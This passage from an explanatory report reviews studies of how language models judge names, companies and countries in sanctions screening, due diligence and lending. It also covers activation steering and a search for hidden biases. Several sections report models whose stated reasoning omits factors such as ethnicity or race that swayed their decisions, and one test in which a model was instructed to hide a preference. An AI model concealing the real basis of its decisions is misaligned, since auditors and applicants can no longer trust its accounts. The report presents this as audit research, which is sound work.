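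The search is the larger problem, since it misses about three listed persons every year. Adding embeddings would find one more every two years but would raise alerts on about 3,000 more innocent customers. With Gemma as the reviewer, those extra alerts would lead to almost no additional investigations. The bank would then miss about 2.9 listed persons a year in total, compared with 3.1 for the policy rule and the plain fuzzy search. That difference is too small to show which system is safer, but the example shows how an inexpensive reviewer can make a wider search practical.

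Huyut suggests an as yet untested combination that might avoid most of the models' errors. Software would compare the dates, the model would judge only the names, and a further check would catch decisions that contradict the model's own findings. DeepSeek wrongly found a date conflict in 18 of its 21 misses. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared the alert even though its own assessments pointed to escalation. If the models' judgments of names stayed the same, the combination would leave three misses for DeepSeek, one for Qwen and 11 for Gemma, out of 1,097 listed people.

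These rates come from synthetic customers and fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, so a larger model may do better. Where a person has to check the model's work, as EU law will require for some of these decisions, Huyut recommends sampling cleared alerts, because an investigator already looks at the escalated ones.

### OpenSanctions Pairs

In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of real records, labeled by whether both describe the same person, company or other entity. The records come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions and belong to OpenSanctions, an organization that merges sanctions lists and other public registers. The labels are based on its analysts' judgments.

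The table shows how OpenSanctions' rule-based software and four models did on samples of the pairs. The last two columns show the share of true matches that each method rejected and the share of pairs of different entities that it wrongly matched. The last column is calculated from the published error counts.

| Method | F1 score | True matches rejected | Different entities matched |
|---|---|---|---|
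| Rule-based software | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher F1 score than OpenSanctions' rule-based software but rejected about 14 times as many true matches. Each of those could be a sanctioned person whom the bank lets through, so choosing by F1 score could be a serious mistake. OpenSanctions deliberately set its software to match too much, because analysts can correct a false match more easily than find a missing one.

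One pair of records shows why the software matched so many different entities. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood but have different fathers and national ID numbers. The software scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that models can also use looser context that older software could not, such as the school a person attended. This could help innocent namesakes if both the list and the customer's file contain such details.

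The models mostly made two kinds of errors. They rejected true matches when one record was in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic script, and they treated small differences, such as a birth date off by one day, as proof that the records described two different people. Huyut's DeepSeek model also made the second error, even though the policy explicitly required it to tolerate such differences.

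Small date errors may be more common in some groups than in others. Converting a date from another calendar can shift it by a day, and officials sometimes enter January 1 when nobody knows the exact birthday. A model that is too strict about dates could miss more listed persons from countries where such errors are common. The January 1 convention could also cause more false positives, because innocent people would share a recorded birthday with someone on a list.

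### Errors across scripts

An overall score is a poor measure of performance across scripts. Only 3.83% of the pairs in Smith and colleagues' data combine a Latin-script record with one in another script, so a model could get all of these wrong and still be right on about 96% of all pairs. Smith and colleagues do not report a separate error rate for them. About a third of all pairs are links that the software merged automatically, such as a politician's term of office. These are all true matches, which raises every method's score.

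*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) isolates the effect of script by giving a model the same pairs of names in two scripts. When asked in Marathi, an Indian language, the small 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of matching pairs with both names in Latin letters and 8.5% with both in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It rejected nearly all pairs of different people in both cases.

The figures are low partly because the task is hard. It includes linking people's birth names to their pseudonyms. Much of the gap between scripts arose because the model applied a stricter threshold for matches in Devanagari. Lowering that threshold would recover many of the lost matches, but not all, because the model was also worse at telling matching from non-matching pairs in Devanagari.

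### A fair test

A tester can compare naming traditions, such as English, Spanish, Arabic, Russian and Chinese, by creating the same four types of customer for each. The tester pairs each customer with an invented sanctions list entry so that the model cannot recall a real sanctioned person.

| Customer | Name compared with the list entry | Date of birth | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed person | Accepted variant spelling | Same | Escalate |
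| Listed person | Accepted variant spelling | Off by a small error | Escalate |
| Namesake | Identical | Clear conflict | Clear |
| Near-name customer | Different family name with similar letters | Same | Clear |

The date discrepancies, nationality, number of aliases and amount of other detail should be the same for every naming tradition. The names should also be equally common, because a shared rare name is stronger evidence of identity than a shared common one, and a bank's policy may reasonably take that into account. People who read the languages should confirm which spellings belong to the same name.

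The search and the reviewer need different test names. Tests of the reviewer use pairs with similar fuzzy-match scores, for instance 85 to 90, so that the spellings differ by about the same amount in every naming tradition. Tests of the search use the spellings that passports and bank staff actually produce. Fixing the scores there would hide any gap between traditions, because the search would then find names from each one equally often by design.

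The tester reports misses and false positives separately for each naming tradition. If a model misses more listed persons with Arabic names than with other names but escalates fewer innocent ones, it treats Arabic names as different too readily, and a changed threshold or instruction may help. Overall accuracy could still be the same for every tradition, because the fewer false positives could offset the extra misses. If both error rates are higher for Arabic names, the model is worse at telling those names apart, and moving the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

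Misses are rare, so the test has to be large. If a model misses 2% of listed persons from one naming tradition and 4% from another, the tester needs about 1,140 listed customers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Huyut had 200 for each type of name and reported the reviewers' misses only as a total across types, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models treated Arabic-origin names worse than others once the search had found them.

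Huyut measured matching errors, as did Smith and colleagues, but neither study isolated the effect of a name's reputation. If a model escalates an innocent man named Abdurrahman, it may have misjudged a spelling, or it may associate Arabic names with terrorism. Their results don't show which.

The namesakes in the test can help separate these explanations. Their names are identical to the listed names, so there are no spelling differences to misjudge, and their dates clearly conflict. If the model still escalates more Arabic-named than English-named customers, difficulty with transliteration cannot be the reason. The tester can then replace an invented list entry with a notorious real one, give the customer the same name and keep the date conflict equally clear. If escalations rise further, that would suggest the model is influenced by what it learned about the listed person in training.

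## Testing assessments of companies and countries

A sanctions reviewer only has to decide whether two names belong to the same party, but an analyst has to judge what a company is like. A famous name such as Google or PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, suggests an answer before anyone reads the evidence.

Studies of how language models respond to such names seem to contradict each other, but most of the disagreement is probably because they measured different things. In one, models favored Western companies, while in another, an American model was too optimistic about Chinese ones. Larger models did worse in one test and better in others.

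### Sentences that already contain the answer

In the largest test, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) put the names of 1,200 companies into about 4,100 sentences. The companies are divided equally among ten industries and six world regions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated the list, and the researchers found no errors in the 200 entries they checked by hand.

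GPT-5.1 also wrote the sentences, with an X where the company's name would go. Each sentence had to imply one label without stating it. The four tasks were to grade a company's financial risk, the severity of a regulatory violation, the quality of a product or service, and the sentiment toward the company. In one sentence from the violation task, several executives at X face charges of widespread accounting fraud and insider trading, so the right label is "Fraud" whether X is Toyota or a Zimbabwean arms maker.

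Sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) labeled every sentence paired with every name. The tests used three languages (English, Chinese and Russian) and four versions of the prompt, and produced about 945 million results for companies alone. The models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere, and the newest dates from April 2025, so the study is weak evidence about current systems.

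The design works only if each sentence contains enough information to determine the answer, and some are ambiguous. One in the financial risk task mentions "noticeable delays and irregularities" that worried stakeholders, which could mean moderate or high risk. The models often missed the intended label, with average F1 scores of 0.62 for financial risk and 0.38 for regulatory violations, where 1 is perfect. The violation task has six labels, so some of the wrong answers were probably close to the intended label. When the wording is ambiguous, it is less clear that a name's influence on the answer is an error.

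### A score relative to the average name

Elbouanani and colleagues first turn the labels into numbers. For financial risk, "No Risk" counts as 4, "Low Risk" as 3, "Moderate" as 2 and "High" as 1. Suppose that for one sentence and one company name, a model gives these labels probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. The expected rating is

s = 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2

The next step compares this rating with the ratings of the same sentence under all the other names:

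δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the ratings across the 1,200 names. If μ is 2.3 and σ is 0.1, the company scores −1 on this sentence. The company's score for a task is its average over all the sentences in that task, and its overall score is its average over the tasks. A positive score means the model rates the name more favorably than the average name.

The score does not show how much the name changed the model's answer. In the example, the name lowered the rating by a tenth of a step on a four-step scale, which might never change a label. If a model lowered the rating by a whole step and its ratings for other names varied ten times as much, the score would also be −1. A company with a high score therefore ranks consistently well above most others across sentences, but its name may have changed few labels or many.

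To check their artificial sentences against real text, the researchers used 383 samples from FinEntity, a collection of financial news. They replaced each company with a placeholder, rewrote details that could conflict with a new name, and ran the name swaps again. The companies' scores on real and artificial text correlated at 0.73 to 0.95, depending on the model and language, so GPT-5.1's writing is unlikely to explain the ranking of names. But this check used short passages and covered only sentiment, not financial risk or violations. It is unknown whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in a full report.

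### Results for companies

Google had the highest overall score, at +0.82, followed by Microsoft at +0.69. PDVSA had the lowest, at −0.59, just below Zimbabwe Defence Industries at −0.54. TEPCO, the Japanese utility that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. Western companies averaged +0.045 and companies from the Global South −0.023. That gap is much smaller than the one between Google and PDVSA, so a company's own reputation matters much more than its region. The regional gap could still matter more for a small supplier with no reputation of its own, because the model may judge it by its country.

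Retail companies averaged +0.054, while pharmaceutical, real estate and defense companies averaged −0.044.

These averages combine some tasks with opposite results. Financial companies scored +0.103 on product quality but −0.139 on regulatory violations, meaning that models judged the same described violation more severely when the company named was a bank. Agricultural companies showed the opposite pattern, with −0.079 on quality and +0.101 on violations. European companies scored well on quality and sentiment but badly on violations, while African companies scored poorly on quality and sentiment but better on violations. The paper's conclusion describes consistent negative associations for companies from the Global South, including in legal tasks, but its results on violations don't support that for African companies. Its discussion of regions gives no separate figure for financial risk.

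A compliance team should therefore test its model on the questions it uses the model to answer. A team that tested only sentiment would expect the model to be harsher on African companies, but in a review of violations the model might be harsher on European ones.

The effect on accuracy was modest. The worst-affected company, an Ethiopian state defense manufacturer, had an average F1 score 0.04 below the norm, and no company's score was more than 0.009 above it.

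### Results for countries

Elbouanani and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 228 countries and territories. The tasks covered diplomatic credibility, humanitarian conditions, breaches of international law and sentiment. Analysts writing about country risk ask similar questions, although none of the tasks was to assign a credit rating.

Western industrialized countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Sweden scored highest, at +0.62, and North Korea lowest, at −1.26, followed by the Gaza Strip and Syria. Region accounts for more of the difference between countries than between companies, since companies within a region vary widely. North Korea's name also reduced accuracy more than any company's name did. It lowered the F1 score by 0.10 on average and by 0.16 in the credibility task, where a sentence about a promise kept or broken should have the same label whichever country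 it names.

The international law task again produced a different ranking. Models judged breaches by the United States, Britain, China and Russia more severely, and breaches by Ukraine and Taiwan less severely. Israel averaged +0.149 on the other three tasks but −0.427 on this one.

The Western preference appeared in English, Chinese and Russian prompts, though scores were more extreme in English. China and Russia each received lower scores in prompts written in their own language than in English ones.

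### Japanese earnings reports with and without a name

An earlier study, *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024), used descriptions of financial performance that companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange published from 2019 to 2023. Seven models rated each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with a prompt that named the company and once with one that did not. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often adding the name changed the rating.

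| Model | Rating changed | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.6% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The study reports no repeated runs of the same prompt, so these rates include an unknown amount of noise. GPT-3.5's ratings rose almost as often as they fell, as they would from noise alone, so its 32.6% may considerably overstate the effect of names. The change of prompt clearly affected GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, because noise can't explain their results. GPT-4o's ratings rose 2.7 times as often as they fell, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell more than five times as often as they rose.

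It is less certain that the particular company mattered, because GPT-4o may give slightly higher ratings whenever a prompt names any company. Running each text under another company's name would have separated the two explanations. The sample text printed in the paper also mentions "the Nissan Group". If the researchers left such names in the versions meant to be nameless, the test would understate the effect.

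Nakagawa and colleagues also compared the companies whose ratings rose with those whose ratings fell. In six of the seven models, the companies whose ratings rose were larger on average. The paper describes the seventh model, GPT-3.5, as biased against small companies, but in the paper's figures the companies it favored were smaller.

### Choosing between companies by name alone

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues at the AI company Domyn (2025) tested this preference for large companies more directly in *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*. They gave four of Alibaba's Qwen models the names of pairs of American companies, with no financial data, and asked which company was the better investment. They put each pair in both orders, used two wordings and ran every prompt three times. For each company, they averaged the probability that the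 model gave to choosing it over the companies it was paired with.

The models' answers favored large companies. In all four models, this average had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 with a company's market value and about the same with its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment). Correlations with profitability, growth and recent returns were weaker and varied more between models. The abstract reports a sample of about 150 companies, but the published confidence intervals imply that the correlations used roughly 85 to 100.

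Industry seemed to matter even more, accounting for 52% to 67% of the variation between companies. However, the published test statistics imply that random groups of the same sizes would account for about 40%, because the sample contained few companies per industry. The effect of industry is still statistically significant in all four models. Software and entertainment companies ranked above tobacco and packaged food companies.

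The models, especially the smaller ones, also tended to give a company similar scores whether they were asked about growth, dividends, risk or any of six other criteria. But a company that pays no dividend, for example, should rank much lower on dividends than on growth.

The training text is a likely cause. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that this text overrepresents large, well-known companies that survived, since the press writes little about those that quietly fail. They also cite findings that models favor large companies when the evidence in a prompt conflicts.

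The Domyn study measures what a model assumes before it reads a file. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gives models balanced and one-sided arguments about investments, which can show whether a preference persists once there is evidence to weigh. A persistent preference would be a more serious problem than the Domyn result, because the model in the Domyn study knows only two names, and large companies with plenty of cash may well be safer investments. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Park and colleagues) notes that earlier work found systematic preferences that differ from model to model, so a bank can't assume that its own model shares Qwen's.

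### American and Chinese models on Chinese companies

A model's knowledge of a company also depends on which country's press it learned from. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and China's DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. From each company's name and ticker, each model forecast the share price and earnings six months ahead and wrote a short description of the business.

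GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, about 12.5% of the average share price, and its descriptions were more positive. It was also less accurate, with an average error 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

The likely reason is missing news. Over two years, the average company appeared in 27 articles in the Chinese financial press but fewer than two in the American press, and the Chinese articles were more often negative. GPT-4.1's assessments were most optimistic relative to DeepSeek's for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in China. For companies whose good news had appeared mainly in China, GPT-4.1's assessments were estimated to be slightly more pessimistic than DeepSeek's.

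Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by adding summaries of Chinese news to both models' prompts. GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan relative to DeepSeek's, which hardly changed, and the gaps on all three tasks were no longer statistically significant. When the models were allowed to search the web instead, the price gap shrank by 78%. An analyst using an American model on a Chinese company should therefore supply local reports rather than rely on the model to find them.

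The models also showed no significant gap on 5,844 American companies or on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the gap on real companies seems to come from what each model learned about them, not from how it responds to a Chinese name. But the test with invented names only compares the two models, so it would not show whether both rate Chinese-sounding names below English ones by the same amount.

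### The same claim in different markets

Models may also react to the market a reader works in. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, had 22 models decide whether 144 financial claims were true or false. They then asked about the same claims again, adding a description of an investor or company owner in a particular region, such as Europe, mainland China or the United Arab Emirates.

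On true claims, settings in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region generally lowered the models' F1 scores, while American settings mostly raised them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater caution in Asian settings. But F1 also falls when a model accepts more false claims, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model rejected more true ones. Only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so a different answer on just one of them changes the share of true claims recognized by more than 4 percentage points.

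This benchmark changes the description of a person and a market, so it doesn't measure a name effect. It is relevant to testers because a system prompt such as "You advise retail investors in Shanghai" may affect a model's judgments even if every name in the file stays the same.

### Western companies favored, or Chinese ones

The results on Western and Chinese companies are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose GPT-4.1 rates an American company 8 out of 10 and a similar Chinese company 6, while DeepSeek rates them 8 and 5. Elbouanani and colleagues compare one model's ratings of different companies, so from GPT-4.1's 8 and 6 they would find a preference for the American company. Cao and colleagues compare different models' ratings of the same company, so from the 6 and 5 they would find GPT-4.1 too optimistic about the Chinese company.

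The two studies also set different tasks. The first gave the model a sentence as evidence, so the name should have made no difference. The second gave it only the name and ticker, so it had to recall facts about the company. A model could therefore recall too little bad news about a Chinese company and still judge a sentence about it less favorably than the same sentence about an American one.

The developer's country explains less. The study found a preference for Western companies across model families, including the Chinese Qwen models, although some Qwen versions rated African companies neutrally or slightly favorably. The two studies tested no models in common, so differences between the models could still contribute.

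### Whether larger models do better

The studies also disagree about the effect of size and capability, and here the choice of measure seems to matter most.

| Study | What it measured | Larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Elbouanani and colleagues | How far a name ranks from the average | More extreme scores (0.105 against 0.076) |
| Nakagawa and colleagues | How often adding a name changes a rating | Fewer changes in two of three model families |
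| Liu and colleagues | Change in F1 when the prompt describes a setting | Smaller changes |
| Dimino and colleagues | Preference between two names | No clear difference |

The first two results in the table can both be true, for the same reason that a gap in rates and a flip rate can disagree. A small model might raise a company's rating by half a step on one sentence and lower it by half a step on the next. This changes many ratings but leaves the average score near zero. A large model might lower the rating by a twentieth of a step on every sentence. This changes few ratings but always ranks the company near the bottom.

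If this explanation is right, larger models change their labels less often but have more consistent preferences. Elbouanani and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check this by counting the changed labels.

The evidence that more capable models do better is also weaker than Nakagawa and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o changed its ratings less often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less often than Claude 3 Haiku, but Gemini 1.5 Pro changed them more often than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Qwen2-7B changed its ratings least often, though it gave usable answers to fewer than a fifth of the texts.

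### Whether a bad reputation is evidence

PDVSA's low score could reflect the company's record. It has had well-documented governance problems, and an analyst who reads about "irregularities" there might reasonably suspect something worse than at Toyota. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect knowledge of the world as well as stereotypes.

The objection is fair when a sentence is ambiguous and the task is to predict what will happen, but not when the task is to grade what the sentence describes. A late filing is a minor violation whether the company is PDVSA or Toyota, so a model that grades it more severely for PDVSA is wrongly grading the company's history along with the filing.

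Companies with unusually high or low scores had lower F1 scores, which might suggest that reputation misleads the models on these test sentences. The study's accuracy figures can't show whether reputation is useful in general, because the researchers wrote each sentence so that its label would be right for any company. Knowledge of a company therefore can't help in this test, even if it would help an analyst predict actual fraud.

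The forecasts of Chinese companies are better evidence, because the researchers could compare them with what happened. GPT-4.1's forecasts were less accurate than DeepSeek's, apparently because its knowledge left out much of the bad news. A company's reputation in a model depends on both what the company did and how much the press wrote about it in languages the model learned from. Heavier coverage may also explain the severe grades for violations by European and publicly traded companies, which regulators and journalists watch closely. If so, a company in a country with a weak press could look better than it is.

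### A due diligence memo

A tester can check each statement in a memo against the earlier rule that an outside fact counts only if it is relevant and has a source the reviewer can open. In an invented example, a British manufacturer asks a model to assess a pipe supplier registered in the United Kingdom. The tester runs the file under two names, Tashkent Pipe Trading and Oxford Pipe Trading, and lists the statements in each memo.

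| Statement | Appears under | Source | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company paid a £12,000 customs penalty in 2024 | Both names | Penalty notice in the file | Counts it |
| One customer accounts for 45% of sales | Both names | Audited accounts | Counts it |
| An Uzbek mill supplies 30% of its pipe and often delivers late | Both names | Contract and delivery records | Counts it as a delivery risk |
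| A Tashkent pipe trader was convicted of bribery in 2019 | Tashkent | Article about a company with another registration number | Removes it |
| The owners may have political connections | Tashkent | None | Removes it and checks the ownership register |
| The company is well established and has a sound reputation | Oxford | None | Removes it |

Reviewers need to remove unsupported praise as well as unsupported suspicion. Google's score is further above average than PDVSA's is below it, so a reviewer who looks only for unfair criticism could miss the larger error.

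Suppose the model's average risk rating over 20 runs is 58 out of 100 for Tashkent and 41 for Oxford. The analyst deletes the unsupported statements, which leaves the same three facts in both memos, and has the model rate each memo again in a new session. The ratings are now 47 and 45. The gap has shrunk from 17 points to 2, and the remaining difference may be noise. If the gap had stayed at 17, the name would be affecting the rating in a way that the memo doesn't show, and editing the text would not help.

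The suspicion about political connections may still be true. If the ownership register shows that a minister's brother holds 40% of the shares, the analyst adds this to the memo as a cited fact, and the rating should rise by the same amount under either name. The analyst should also check the register for every supplier. The model's output mentioned political connections only under the name Tashkent Pipe Trading, so the analyst would have missed the same owner under the name Oxford Pipe Trading.

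## What equal outcomes can hide

Equal approval rates in a name-swap test show only how the model treats those names, in those files, under that prompt. The rates could diverge after a new prompt or a model update, and the model might react to some other detail that the test didn't swap. A lender can learn more by looking for traces of the applicant's group in the model's internal representation, and by searching for factors that change decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning.

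### A difference inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann, writing in a personal capacity and not for the Bank of England, also examined the internal workings of Gemma 3 12B, the model they had tested on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. It had approved 27.27% of the versions with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, with nearly the same confidence for both groups.

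Gemma processes text in 48 layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the numbers at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole application. For each pair, they subtracted the White-named version's numbers from the Black-named version's, then averaged the results over all pairs. Averaging removes most of the differences specific to one pair of names and leaves the general difference between the two groups.

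The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The full representation also got larger, so the difference was about 1% of its size at both layer 24 and layer 46. A large internal difference need not have a large effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no relation between the size of the internal difference and how well adding it changed the model's output.

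### Adding the difference back

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it works. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's numbers with

original numbers + k × average difference

and let the model finish. Setting k to 1 would add about as much as swapping a White-associated name for a Black-associated one normally does. Tripathy and Buckmann used values from 5 to 40. To push the model the other way, toward White-associated names, they subtracted the difference instead.

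Tripathy and Buckmann tried this on 32 applications that Gemma had approved under White-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, with k at 40, nearly all the approvals became denials. The same change in early or late layers had little effect, even though the difference is largest in the late ones. They then took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where a k of 10 reversed all 32 decisions. They conclude that the late layers still hold information that could change the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it by then. The difference from layer 46 is much larger to begin with, so the lower k alone does not show a stronger signal.

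The effect was lopsided, as pushing denied applicants toward either group rarely produced an approval. Denied applicants may have been further from the cutoff, since Gemma turned down almost three-quarters of the files. A better test of the asymmetry is to push approved Black-named applicants toward White-associated names. If they were also then denied, almost any strong push might be enough to reverse an approval. The paper describes the effects of this reverse push as minimal, but it also describes these applicants as if Gemma had denied them, so the result is uncertain.

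### Placebo tests and replications

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals. They take this as evidence that the original effect came from race rather than from changing names in general.

The placebo is a weaker control than it seems, because a same-group difference is almost guaranteed to be small. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, differences that point in different directions cancel out when averaged. Multiplying both differences by 40 therefore gives the placebo a weaker push than the main test, and Tripathy and Buckmann don't report a comparison at equal strength. The main test multiplied a difference of 1% of the representation's size by 40. The resulting change of about 40% might disrupt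 a decision whatever its direction.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used stricter controls in a study of seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal. Raj compared each learned direction with a random direction of the same size, one built from shuffled labels, and one that disturbed unrelated output by the same amount. The learned directions clearly did better than all three, so steering can isolate something specific. Some of the steering also damaged abilities that Raj had not protected when choosing how strongly to steer. An auditor who repeats the mortgage test should include the same controls and check that the steered model still responds sensibly to credit scores.

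The mortgage test also needs a control for the answer letters. B always meant "deny", so the push may have favored the letter B instead of denial. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of effect in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* When they reassigned the answer letters in a set of questions about social norms, the push followed the old letter more than the intended meaning. In another dataset it mostly followed the meaning. Repeating the mortgage test with A for deny and B for approve would show which happened there.

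Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also approved both groups about equally while their internal differences grew. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and on Black-named applicants, whereas in Gemma it worked best on the other group, so an auditor can't assume that a hidden difference always works against the same group. In Llama, steering disrupted the model's output before it reliably changed decisions, and the combined probability of A and B fell below half. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model's small size may be the reason, but overly strong steering could also explain it.

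### Bias or risk

The hidden difference can reasonably be called bias. The model separates applicants by race, and at some layers that information can decide the outcome, so equal approvals depend on the model continuing not to use it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that read images. When the worker's gender was unclear, some models represented a florist or a nurse as female internally but answered "male" when forced to choose. The paper concludes that training had hidden the association without removing it. Such hidden associations matter when a system uses the model's internal representations directly. For example, a bank might turn each loan file into an embedding and feed it to a conventional model that predicts default, which would bypass whatever the language model learned about giving fair answers.

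The difference can also be read as only a risk. In the ordinary name-swap test, k is about 1, and approvals barely changed. No applicant's name produces a push 40 times that size. A model can also encode someone's group without using it against them, and some tasks require that information. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), training that suppresses sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias. A compliance model that checks rejection letters for discrimination would need those concepts.

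The second reading fits the mortgage result better. A difference that changes decisions only when a researcher alters the model's internals is a reason for more testing, but it isn't evidence that the lender has treated anyone unfairly. If an ordinary change to the prompt or the file produces a gap in outcomes, the system is biased in that setting.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models evaluate résumés and instructed them to avoid bias. With a simple prompt, four open models, including Gemma 3 12B, showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture produced gaps of up to 11 percentage points. Removing information about race and gender from the models' internals nearly closed the gaps, so this information probably contributed to them.

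The gaps favored Black candidates, whereas steering Gemma toward Black-associated names in the mortgage test caused denials. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that a steering test may not predict which group a real gap will favor. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing Gemma's instructions, or training it a little further, could make it treat the two groups unequally. A lender should therefore rerun its name-swap test whenever it changes the prompt or retrains the model.

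### Finding factors the reasoning leaves out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for biases that needs only a model's outputs. For lending, the researchers began with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model read 30 of them and suggested details that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's tone or religion. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite. A third model removed details that couldn't be changed cleanly, which left 152 candidate details.

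The model under test then made a decision on both versions and explained its reasoning. The search kept a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test, corrected for the number of candidates. Another model read the explanations in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cited the factor as a reason, the search dropped it, because its influence was already visible in the explanations.

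The search found 52 hidden effects across seven models from 2025 and three tasks (lending, hiring and university admissions). In one of the largest, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-ethnicity version of a loan application 6.0 percentage points more often than the majority-ethnicity version, over 1,490 pairs. It cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, Andre Thompson is a 55-year-old janitor who earns $156,564 and wants to buy a motorcycle. When the application described Thompson as Caucasian, the model rejected the loan, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and "potential fraud or misrepresentation". It approved the loan when Thompson was described as African American, and cited the same income as a strength.

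The model judged each version only once, so that single pair could have differed by chance, and leaving ethnicity out of the explanation would then be correct. The published significance level implies that about 150 decisions changed, roughly 120 in favor of the minority version and 30 against. If chance changed decisions equally often in both directions, it would account for about 60 of the 150 and ethnicity for the other 90, far more than the explanations acknowledged.

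Both versions used the same name and stated the ethnicity outright, so this is not a name effect. In lending, the closest result to a name effect came from the open model QwQ-32B, which approved applicants with minority-sounding names 2.2 percentage points more often.

The search can also find factors that a name-swap test would miss. Gemma 3 12B, the model that treated names equally in the mortgage test, approved applications in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with grammatical errors. Its output mentioned language in 1.0% of the changed decisions. A lender might not think to test for this difference, which could disadvantage immigrants whatever their names.

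A factor can have an effect even if it doesn't appear in the results. The search tests only factors the first model suggests, and deliberately leaves out those the tested model cites openly. A lender has to review the cited factors too, since openly citing an applicant's ethnicity would be worse than hiding it. The researchers also use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, so someone still has to decide whether each factor is a legitimate reason.

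In a test with known effects, the researchers instructed a model to favor certain applicants and conceal it, and the search caught 34 of 40 cases. It missed the other six because the model that read the explanations wrongly judged that they cited the factor.

### Explanations as audit evidence

A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision, so it should be tested like any other output. An explanation that doesn't mention race is very weak evidence that race had no effect. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of these cases.

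Mentioning an attribute doesn't prove that it influenced the decision either. In the loan test, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics but sometimes added that they were irrelevant to the decision. A reviewer who searched explanations for words such as "ethnicity" would flag Grok and clear Claude, although ethnicity had a larger hidden effect on Claude's loan decisions than on Grok's.

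Explanations are still useful for finding factors to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* compares QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its loan decisions. The three factors that each left uncited included race or ethnicity. This suggests that most influences appear in the reasoning, but that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily expose the rest.

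An auditor learns more by comparing the two explanations in a matched pair than by reading either alone. A reviewer who saw only Thompson's rejection would probably accept it, because a janitor's high income is reasonable to question. Comparing it with the approval shows that the model treated the same income as a warning sign in one case and a strength in the other. As with the unequal denial codes in the mortgage tests, the stated reasons can reveal unequal treatment.

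### When each check is worth its cost

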